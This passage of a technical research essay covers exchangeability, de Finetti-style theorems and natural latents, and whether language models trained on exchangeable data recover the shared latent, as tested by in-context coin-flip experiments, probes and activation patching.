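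One latent can still be enough if the observer knows how the groups differ. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) lets a known weight function modify the distribution of each sample, and studies when the samples are independent given a common base distribution. Suppose 70% of photographs show grass, but one website keeps photographs with grass three times as often as others. Then 87.5% of the website's photographs show grass, and anyone who knows the rule can recover the original 70%.

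### Three boxes of doughnuts

In a comment, yehuda rimon, a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work, gave an example that lies between equal and unrelated groups. Every day, someone takes one doughnut from each of three boxes. The doughnuts are big or small, and vanilla or chocolate. All three boxes have the same proportion of big doughnuts, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same proportion of vanilla. Rimon asked whether the extra correlation between boxes 1 and 2 means that there is no natural latent, even though all three boxes have the same size ratio.

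Doughnuts from one box are exchangeable from day to day, so each box is a group. One doughnut gives very little information, so let each block be 1,000 doughnuts from one box. Suppose that size and flavour are independent within a box, and that the size ratio and the two flavour ratios could each be anything from 0 to 100%, independently of one another.

Every block determines the size ratio to within about 1.6 percentage points. But the size ratio doesn't mediate between the blocks, because given that ratio, blocks 1 and 2 still share 3.9 bits about their flavour ratio. Adding the flavour ratio to the latent makes the three blocks conditionally independent, but then redundancy fails. Box 3 provides no information about the flavour ratio of the other boxes, while boxes 1 and 2 together provide about 4.9 bits.

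So whole doughnuts have no good natural latent if each box alone must reveal it, but they do have one under weak redundancy. Whichever box is missing, we can still learn the flavour ratio shared by boxes 1 and 2 from at least one of them, and the missing box would add at most about 0.8 bits about the two ratios.

Another commenter suggested splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour. The sizes have a latent common to all three boxes under either form of redundancy, but the flavours have one only across boxes 1 and 2. The commenter conceded that almost any collection of things can be split so that some part has a shared latent, and proposed checking how much of the original information that part contains. Size accounts for half the information in a doughnut if both ratios are equally uncertain, so it passes this test easily.

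The original question also mentioned that none of the boxes had ever contained a tennis ball. If an observer was already sure of this, it isn't part of the latent, because a fact known with certainty has no entropy. If the observer thought the boxes might all contain tennis balls, the first doughnut from any box would rule that out.

### Groups too small to reveal their latent

All this assumes large groups, but many real groups are small, such as a wedding album or the posts of one user. As a simple model, suppose we have 1,000 coins, each with its own bias between 0 and 1, and flip each coin twice.

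If one block contains the first flip of every coin and the other contains the second, the blocks share about 82 bits of information. The list of 1,000 biases mediates exactly between them, but someone who has seen one block could still learn 197 bits about the list from the other. An empty latent leaves the 82 bits unexplained. Neither latent is close to natural, and the errors grow with the number of coins.

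As with the twin dogs, both flips of a coin belong in the same block, so each coin counts as one sample. The blocks then share only what the coins have in common, such as how widely their biases vary. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) describes such *hierarchical* models, in which each sample has its own latent and a further latent governs all of these. In one example, a hidden coin flip before every draw determines which of two urns the ball comes from. Other draws can't reveal which urn a given ball came from, but a long series of draws provides evidence about the coin.

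Small groups also limit what the further latent can contain. When each coin is flipped twice, the probabilities of the outcomes depend only on the average bias and the average squared bias, so even infinitely many coins give no other information about how the biases vary. With unlimited coins in each block, these two averages are an exact natural latent, but the full distribution of biases is not, because it can't be recovered from pairs of flips.

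### Tables and networks

Some samples belong to two groups at once, such as film ratings in a table, where each rating has a user and a film. If an observer has no reason to distinguish one user from another or one film from another, reordering whole rows or whole columns leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged, but moving single ratings may change them.

David Aldous and Douglas Hoover extended de Finetti's theorem to such tables around 1980. If a table has infinitely many rows and columns, and reordering either leaves its joint distribution unchanged, then it has the same distribution as

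Xᵢⱼ = f(α, Uᵢ, Vⱼ, Wᵢⱼ),

where f is a fixed function and α, the U's, the V's and the W's are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. In the film example, α affects every rating, Uᵢ describes user i, Vⱼ describes film j, and Wᵢⱼ is the noise in a single rating. In a network, where the rows and the columns are the same people, one set of U's describes both, so Xᵢⱼ = f(α, Uᵢ, Uⱼ, Wᵢⱼ), with Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ if friendship is mutual.

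Suppose half of the users prefer horror and half prefer comedy, and the films are also half horror and half comedy. A user likes a film with probability 90% if it suits their taste and 10% otherwise. Nobody records the tastes or the genres. Any three ratings are independent. But the probability that Ann and Ben both like films A and B is 8.8%, while the probability that four different people, each rating a different film, all like their films is 6.25%. If Ann likes both films and Ben likes A, he likes B with probability 70%.

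What two blocks have in common depends on how someone cuts the table. For 1,000 users and 1,000 films:

- If each rating goes to one of the two blocks at random, both blocks contain about 500 ratings by every user and of every film. Either block is enough to sort all the users and films into two kinds, almost with certainty. The natural latent contains 1,999 bits, one for each user and film, less one because swapping the labels "horror" and "comedy" throughout changes nothing.
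- If each block contains half of the users and all the films, the blocks share only the sorting of the films, which is 999 bits.
- If the blocks have neither users nor films in common, they share nothing.

More generally, blocks with no row or column in common are independent given α, the latent that affects the whole table. Choosing such blocks is like choosing distant chunks of a magnet. Two ratings are "near" if they share a user or a film, and an observer who wants to learn only α has to choose blocks that are not near each other.

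### Separating independent causes

Data from many groups can also show that a group's latent consists of independent parts. Suppose a patient's symptom X leads to a diagnosis Y. If all the patients are i.i.d. draws from one distribution, we can't tell from their data whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because any joint distribution equals both P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y).

Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, show that exchangeable data can be more informative. Besides exchangeability, they assume that for someone who knows the symptoms of a hospital's first n patients, the symptom of the next patient is uninformative about the first n diagnoses. There are then two latents for each hospital, θ for how common the symptom is and ψ for how doctors diagnose it:

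P[x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ] = ∫∫ p(x₁|θ) p(y₁|x₁, ψ) × … × p(xₙ|θ) p(yₙ|xₙ, ψ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

De Finetti's original theorem gives a single directing distribution for the pairs. The added assumption makes θ and ψ statistically independent, so knowing how common the symptom is in a hospital gives no information about how its doctors diagnose it.

Two patients per hospital are enough to find the direction of causation if there are many hospitals. In a simulation by Guo, Tóth and colleagues, a patient has the symptom with probability θ, and the diagnosis (yes or no) matches the symptom except with probability ψ. Both θ and ψ average 25% but vary between hospitals. Given the second patient's symptom, the second diagnosis gives no further information about the first patient's symptom. But given only that the first diagnosis is "no", the first patient has the symptom with probability 14% if the second diagnosis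 is "yes" and 8% if it is "no". If Y caused X, the pattern would be reversed. The difference is small, so the method needs many hospitals. In the simulation, its accuracy converged to 100% as the number of environments rose towards 4,000. The simulations of four-variable systems used 100,000 environments. A long record from one hospital would not help, because θ and ψ would each have only one value. The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both X and Y.

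Later work builds on the theorem:

- Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Finetti*, calculate the effects of interventions in such data. One patient's record is evidence about ψ, so it changes the predicted effect of an intervention on another patient, which can't happen with i.i.d. data.
- *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) extends the approach to learning hidden variables from data.
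- *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) studies whether language models can answer what-if questions from examples in their prompt.
- Brogueira and Figueiredo trained a neural network only on artificial data from a hierarchical exchangeable model. It performed competitively on the Tübingen dataset, which has 108 real pairs of cause and effect, such as the altitude and temperature of cities. They consider this strong evidence that the model is realistic, although methods with different assumptions do about as well on the same pairs.
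- Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, replace reordering with any symmetry that leaves a causal mechanism unchanged. In a production process that repeats every three steps, for example, the symmetry is a shift by three steps. They use it to predict what will happen after an upgrade to one step, from separate tests of the new equipment.

### Samples that are nearly exchangeable

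Partial exchangeability doesn't suit attributes that vary gradually, such as publication date. If each date is a separate group, the assumption doesn't imply that Tuesday's documents resemble Monday's more than those from ten years earlier. If documents are grouped by decade instead, the assumption treats each decade as uniform and allows a change of any size between one decade and the next.

Campbell and colleagues therefore define *local exchangeability*. Each sample X_t has an attribute t, such as a date, and a function d(t, t′) between 0 and 1 gives the distance between two attributes. The distance has to be symmetric, and zero from an attribute to itself. The samples are locally exchangeable if, for every finite set T of attributes and every rule π that assigns a different attribute π(t) to each t in T,

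d_TV(X_T, X_π(T)) ≤ Σ d(t, π(t)), summed over all t in T.

The left side is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two collections of samples give to the same event. If d is always zero, the samples are exchangeable. If d is zero within groups and 1 across them, the samples are partially exchangeable. If d is 1 for any two different attributes, the condition holds for all data and is therefore useless.

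Suppose that the distance d between two documents is 0.0001 times the number of days between their dates, up to a maximum of 1. Swapping two documents published one day apart changes the probability of any event by at most 0.0002, since each document contributes 0.0001. If they are a year apart, the limit is 0.073. The contributions add up, so moving each of 1,000 documents by ten days gives a limit of 1, which is no constraint because a probability can never change by more than 1.

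Campbell and colleagues prove a version of de Finetti's theorem for such data. It requires infinitely many samples arbitrarily close to every attribute. The samples are then locally exchangeable if and only if there are random distributions G_t, one for each attribute, such that

- given all the G_t, the samples are independent and each X_t comes from G_t;
- for every event A, the expected difference between G_t(A) and G_t′(A) is at most d(t, t′).

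The family of distributions is unique, except for differences that have probability zero for each attribute. In the example, the share of documents that mention a given word changes by at most 0.01 percentage points per day on average, and by at most 3.65 points per year.

The limit applies only on average, so sudden changes are possible if their timing is unpredictable, as when a news event makes a word common overnight. But if an observer knows in advance that an archive will change its scanner on 1 March, documents from just before and just after that date aren't locally exchangeable, and the observer should put them in separate groups.

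The distance also can't shrink too quickly as two dates approach each other. If it were proportional to the square of the gap, dividing a year into n equal steps would limit the total change to n × C/n² = C/n for some constant C. Since n can be as large as we like, the change must be zero and the documents exchangeable. Campbell and colleagues prove this for distances that shrink faster than the square of the gap, but the same argument works for any power above 1.

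### Estimating the latent for one date

An observer can estimate G_t from documents with nearby dates. More documents reduce the random error, but more distant documents introduce bias. Campbell and colleagues add the documents in order of distance, with less weight for more distant ones, and stop when another document would do more harm than good. The expected squared error in any share is then at most

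1/(4M) + μ,

where M is the number of documents used and μ is their average distance from the date.

With ten documents a day and the distance above, the rule uses about 450 documents from the 22 days on either side, and the typical error is at most about 4 percentage points. A longer archive doesn't reduce the error, because documents outside this window get no weight. With 1,000 documents a day, the rule uses only two days on either side, and the limit on the typical error falls to 1.3 points.

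In *Local Exchangeability*, an earlier version of the paper, Campbell, Syed and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to 11,266 bicycle crashes in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They estimated the probability of a severe injury for each time of day, using a distance that puts 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. two hours apart. Setting the distance to zero pools all the crashes, and making it very large bases each estimate only on crashes from the same time of day. Between these extremes, the estimates change smoothly.

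Observers often know dates only roughly. Campbell and colleagues also bound how much information about G is lost when documents are dated only by month. But this bound grows with the number of documents, and in the example it rules out nothing beyond a few hundred documents. They acknowledge that their definition leads to loose bounds. They don't know whether the theorem has a finite version comparable to Diaconis and Freedman's for exchangeable samples.

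### Two kinds of nearness

Local exchangeability, unlike full exchangeability, requires a distance d. This distance is between attributes and need not resemble distance in space. In an example by Campbell and colleagues, the measurement at a point t is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean θt², where θ is unknown. The points 5 and −5 are ten units apart, but d between them is zero because the mean is 25θ at both.

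If the distributions G_t exist, the smallest distance that satisfies the definition is the largest expected difference between G_t(A) and G_t′(A) over all events A. Two observers who make the same predictions will therefore calculate the same distance without having to agree on d in advance. But they must already use the same attributes, and a document has several they could choose, including its date, author, length and website.

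This distance plays almost the opposite role to distance in physics. Moving chunks of gas apart makes them independent given the temperature and pressure. Two documents with the same date are already independent given G, and nearness means only that they come from similar distributions. So physical distance helps with mediation, while nearness between samples helps with redundancy, because only nearby samples reveal the same G_t.

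Some data have both kinds of nearness. Suppose two newspapers publish the same agency report on the same day. If we replace one of the two articles with another from that day, the probability that the texts are identical falls from 1 to almost zero. Local exchangeability would require this probability to stay the same, because the distance between the dates is zero. Like other copies, such articles belong in one block.

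The two kinds of nearness call for different blocks. To learn about every period, an observer can assign documents alternately to two blocks, so that both cover all dates. For a rough calculation, suppose that the fraction of documents with some feature takes an unrelated value in each of 120 months, and that each block has 150 documents a month. The blocks then share about 300 bits of information about the 120 fractions, and the redundancy error is about 60 bits, or half a bit per month. If the fraction stayed constant, the same blocks would share 6 bits about it, with an error of half a bit.

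To learn only what lasts, the observer can take one block from an early period and the other from a much later one. The blocks then share only what the two periods have in common. In the earlier example of a drifting share, two unlimited blocks share 1.2 bits when the correlation between the periods is 0.9, and would share only 0.007 bits if it were 0.1. Features that don't drift remain in the latent however long the gap. Time between documents can therefore act as a filter, as distance does in the telephone theorem, but local exchangeability doesn't guarantee this, because it limits how quickly the distributions can change without requiring them to change.

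## Do trained models recover the shared latent?

The directing distribution is a property of the data, and a neural network trained on the data need not contain anything like it. Three kinds of evidence bear on whether it does. First, the network's predictions may match those of an ideal observer who infers the latent. Second, a researcher may be able to read a summary of that inference from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Third, replacing that summary inside the network may change its predictions as the theory predicts. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another.

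### What the best predictor needs to keep

Developers train language models to predict the next word of a text. The training penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and on average the true conditional probabilities incur the lowest penalty. For exchangeable samples, de Finetti's theorem gives these probabilities the form

P[xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ] = ∫ Q(xₙ₊₁) dμ(Q | x₁, …, xₙ),

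which is an average over the possible directing distributions, weighted by their probability given the samples so far. A model that predicts perfectly therefore acts as if it had inferred the latent. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, use this argument to explain why language models might learn what documents are about, although nobody trains them to.

For a coin with a uniformly distributed bias, any particular sequence of n flips with r heads has probability r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. Dividing the probability of the same sequence followed by another head by this figure gives the best prediction:

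P(heads) = [(r + 1)!(n − r)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!] = (r + 1)/(n + 2).

If all biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand, the best prediction for the next flip after 7 heads in 10 is 8/12, or about 67%. Ten flips can come out in 1,024 ways but lead to only 11 different predictions, because the prediction depends on the counts of heads and tails and not on their order. An observer with a different prior uses the same counts but makes a different prediction. If the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that does so 25% of the time, 7 heads in 10 flips give a prediction of 74%.

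The counts are only evidence about the bias. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, argue that such a predictor still represents uncertainty about the latent, because that uncertainty amounts to uncertainty about samples not yet seen. One can measure it by letting the predictor generate a long continuation, feeding each generated flip back in, and recording the share of heads. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the predictor behaves like Pólya's urn with 8 red and 4 black balls. Over many continuations, the long-run shares average 67% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which exactly matches the ideal observer's uncertainty about the bias.

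### Predictions after generated samples

Researchers can test this in language models through *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a condition that exchangeable predictions must satisfy. If the samples are exchangeable, the next one and the one k places later have the same distribution given the samples so far:

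P[Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ] = P[Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ].

Generating samples and then predicting must therefore give, on average, the same answer as predicting immediately. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the next flip is heads with probability 2/3, which raises the prediction to 9/13, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 8/13. The expected prediction is still 2/3. The predictions form a martingale, like the gambler's capital in the betting tests.

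Falck and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a drug company that has trial results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The generated results contain no new information, so if they shift the forecast on average, the model has made up evidence.

The models tested were Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each, and OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, the prompt contained 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the models generated continuations of 25 or 100 flips. The tests checked whether the average generated flip drifted over the continuation, and whether each generated flip was as strongly related to later flips as to the next one. The benchmark was the range of results from an ideal observer with a uniform prior, simulated in the same way.

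Most models stayed within the range on the short continuations, although GPT-4 left it at biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Violations were more frequent on the long ones. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on normally distributed numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases. A third check measured how quickly the continuations became less varied as the prompt grew. This happened more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for an ideal observer.

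These results rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. How far they count against approximate inference is less clear, because small errors add up when a model conditions on its own output. A model with a 1% chance of deviating at each step does so at least once in 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues expected this, so they relied mainly on short continuations.

Passing the first two checks would not prove exchangeability either. The program that moves its estimate of a coin's bias 1% of the way towards each new result passes both. If its estimate is p, the next one is 0.99p + 0.01 with probability p and 0.99p otherwise, so the expected next estimate is p. But its predictions depend heavily on the order of the flips. The program should fail the third check, because its continuations don't converge as the prompt gets longer.

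Later work has tried to enforce the condition or make it testable. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats language models as only approximately Bayesian over long continuations, so its method encourages generation that doesn't depend on order and filters out samples that break the assumption. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) applies the martingale condition to transformers that choose actions. The test requires a model that can generate its own future data, so the paper introduces two model variants that can.

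### Order within a prompt

Changing the order of examples in a prompt tests exchangeability more directly, and language models often fail this test. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested several open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the predictions significantly, but even 100 didn't bring them fully into line with the true bias.

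Gupta and colleagues then used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The models' predictions roughly followed Bayesian updating, but a version that discounts older flips fitted them better. This version multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a factor γ below 1 before adding each new flip. With γ = 0.95, for example, the predicted chance of heads after all 100 flips is about 29%, whereas an observer who weighs all flips equally predicts 50%.

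No mixture of fixed coins can produce predictions that discount older flips, but discounting isn't necessarily a mistake. The coin in this experiment did change, and in ordinary text recent words are usually the most relevant. The models behave like Schwarz's observer, who takes seriously the possibility that order matters.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply to Falck and colleagues that the useful question is how much order sensitivity worsens predictions. A predictor's average penalty exceeds the ideal observer's by the divergence between their predictions. If the order of the examples carries no information, this excess is the sum of the excess for the prediction averaged over all orders and an additional penalty for using only one order. Suppose that the ideal prediction is 66.7% and the model predicts 60% for one order and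 73.3% for another. The averaged prediction has no excess penalty, and using a single order adds about 0.015 bits on average, so the penalty for a 13-point swing can be small.

Chlon and colleagues measured the excess loss of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 relative to an ideal observer that predicts (r + ½)/(n + 1), which is close to the earlier formula. With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the excess loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. They conclude that such models are competitive with Bayesian prediction even though they aren't exchangeable.

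For comparison with the 0.020 bits, an ideal observer who has seen n flips loses about 0.72/n bits per flip because they don't know the bias exactly, which is 0.003 bits after 256 flips. By this rough calculation, the smaller model predicts about as well as an ideal observer who has seen only about 30 of the 256 flips, and the larger one as well as an observer who has seen about 50. We would expect this from a model that discounts old flips.

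A transformer receives the position of each word as a separate input. To test whether this input causes the order dependence, Chlon and colleagues restarted the numbering within every example. The variance between orders fell by a factor of 21, while the prediction loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. They also trained small transformers on coin flips. Without position inputs, these gave the same prediction for every order, to within rounding error. With position inputs, the predictions varied slightly, but even the worst order raised the loss by less than 0.01 bits per flip. So a network trained directly on exchangeable sequences can come very close to the ideal predictions, and it can ignore order completely if its design excludes positions.

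A language model needs positions, but the order of the examples in its prompt may matter little in practice. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rearranging the eight examples typically changed Qwen2.5's probability for the correct answer by 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over 16 orders barely changed its accuracy.

Larger models aren't always closer to the ideal. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with (r + 1)/(n + 2) over 100 flips. The small models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, and the large models' often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models also gave visibly different predictions depending on whether they saw the flips one at a time in a conversation or all at once. All the language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so current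 ones may behave differently.

### Topics and counts in the activations

In *Deep de Finetti*, the samples are the words of a document. The experiments use a standard *topic model*, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA). A topic is a probability distribution over words. For example, a geology topic makes "mineral" and "sedimentary" likely. Each document has its own mixture of topics, and LDA generates each word by picking a topic from this mixture and then a word from that topic. The words are exchangeable, and once the topics are known, the mixture determines the directing distribution.

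Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each from a model with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and trained small networks on them. They fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts each document's topic mixture from the network's activations. A simple probe is less likely to work out the topics itself instead of reading them from the activations. The table shows how often the probe's top topic matched the document's true top topic. When α is higher, documents mix topics more evenly, which makes the task harder.

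| Source of the topic estimate | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts the next word | 82.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| BERT, which fills in hidden words | 83.6% | 51.5% | 46.6% |
| LDA itself | 87.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| Word vectors trained together with the probe | 85.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% |

The last row is a reason to interpret the probe results cautiously. It uses no language model, only one vector per word, yet it is nearly as accurate as LDA. Single words reveal so much about topics that a probe can succeed on any network that keeps track of which words occurred.

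Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control. They generated five datasets from five different topic models, trained a transformer on each, and trained new probes to predict each dataset's topics from each transformer's activations. If the transformers only recorded the words, probing should have worked for every pairing of transformer and dataset. The probes worked well only when the transformer had been trained on data from the same topic model. So the activations had kept what was useful for predicting the transformer's training data and lost much of the rest. The contrast was weaker for BERT.

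Real text isn't exchangeable, but a document's topic depends little on word order. Zhang and colleagues fitted LDA with 20 topics to about 18,000 newsgroup posts and to a collection of Wikipedia articles, then used a probe to predict LDA's estimates from the activations of existing language models. With the best model, the probe matched LDA's top topic for 62.9% of the posts and 88.5% of the Wikipedia texts. With an untrained, randomly initialized GPT-2, it reached 27.3% and 58.1%, so a good part of the accuracy doesn't depend on training the language model. The probe was also more accurate where the model predicted the next word better, as the predictor argument suggests. But the targets were LDA's estimates, so a match shows only that the activations contain the information in LDA's summary. The network may divide the subject matter into quite different topics.

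A network's *embedding* is the vector of activations from which it computes its prediction. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) prove in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that if a network predicts exchangeable samples perfectly, its embedding is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning it contains everything the samples so far reveal about the latent.

Updating a prediction about a coin requires knowing the number of flips as well as the current prediction. The best prediction is a 50% chance of heads both after one head in 2 flips and after 500 heads in 1,000, and an embedding containing only this number would be enough to predict the next flip. But if that flip is heads, the best prediction rises to 60% in the first case and to only 50.05% in the second. A transformer doesn't need the number of flips in its latest embedding, because it can look back at earlier positions.

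Zhang, Li and Griffiths trained three-layer transformers on 10,000 sequences of 500 samples, which were coin flips or numbers from normal or exponential distributions. Linear probes recovered the statistics that an ideal observer would keep, such as the mean. They also recovered them for sequences outside the training range, such as normal distributions with means around 5 when the training means were around 1. After ten numbers, a probe could recover the tenth exactly but the other nine only roughly, so the embedding didn't simply store the list.

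In another experiment, the samples were points scattered evenly inside one of 784 possible rectangles. A probe on the embedding identified the right rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50.

Large pretrained models contain similar information. Chlon and colleagues used probes to recover the number of heads and the number of flips together from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 almost perfectly (R² = 0.9998, where 1 is perfect). But the number of flips is easy to recover because it follows from the position in the prompt. The proportion of heads matters more for the prediction, and the probes recovered it less accurately, with an R² of 0.90 for Qwen2.5 and 0.78 for Llama 3.1.

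### From readable to used

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use to produce its output. To test whether Qwen2.5 uses the information, Chlon and colleagues applied *activation patching*. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with different counts, copied part of the activations from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second prediction moved towards the first. Copying a small set of directions fitted for the purpose produced 88% of the full change at layer 24 and 85% at layer 26. Copying random directions had no effect.

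This is good evidence that something related to the counts drives the prediction, but weaker evidence that the network uses the counts themselves. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers at this size, so activations near the output may already hold the finished prediction, which would transfer just as well. Changing the number of flips at an earlier layer, while keeping the proportion of heads the same, would distinguish use of the counts from transfer of a finished prediction. The more flips an ideal observer has seen, the less its prediction should change after the next one.

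Another experiment by Samanta and colleagues shows that a larger model can be better at inferring the latent but worse at using it to predict. They sorted film viewers into four types with different tastes, showed a model 50 ratings by one viewer, and asked two multiple-choice questions: which type the viewer was, and how the viewer would rate another film. They measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and an ideal observer's. From the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to the one with 70 billion, the distance for the type fell from 0.61 to 0.45, but the distance for the rating rose from 0.28 to 0.53. Some distance was inevitable because the models received only each type's average ratings while the ideal observer had the full distributions, but that doesn't explain why predictions got worse as knowledge of the type improved.

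### Same predictions, different variables

Suppose three networks all predict heads with probability exactly (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r heads in n coin flips. The first stores r and n, the second stores the whole list of flips, and the third stores its current prediction and n. After 1,000 flips, the first and third each store about 10 bits of information, and the second stores about 726. No test of the predictions can distinguish the networks, because their predictions are always the same.

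All three variables mediate between the flips so far and the next 1,000. Any mediator determines any redundant variable, so each of them determines, to within 0.058 bits, whether at least half of the next 1,000 flips will be heads. The theorem guarantees that the network contains this information, but not that a linear probe can find it.

None of the three is a natural latent, because an observer can't recover any of them from the next 1,000 flips. A probe that finds the counts has found the evidence an observer would use to estimate the latent. To test for the latent, a researcher could give a network two separate blocks from the same source and read a candidate variable from each run. The researcher would then measure how well the two readings agree and how much information the blocks still share once the variable is known. The experiments above measured neither.

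The guarantee also assumes that the network's predictions equal the ideal observer's. An excess loss of 0.020 bits per flip, if it continued over a block of 1,000 flips, would add up to 20 bits, about five times the 3.9 bits that two such blocks share. An excess that is small for predicting the next flip can therefore be too large to guarantee that the network's variable matches another observer's.
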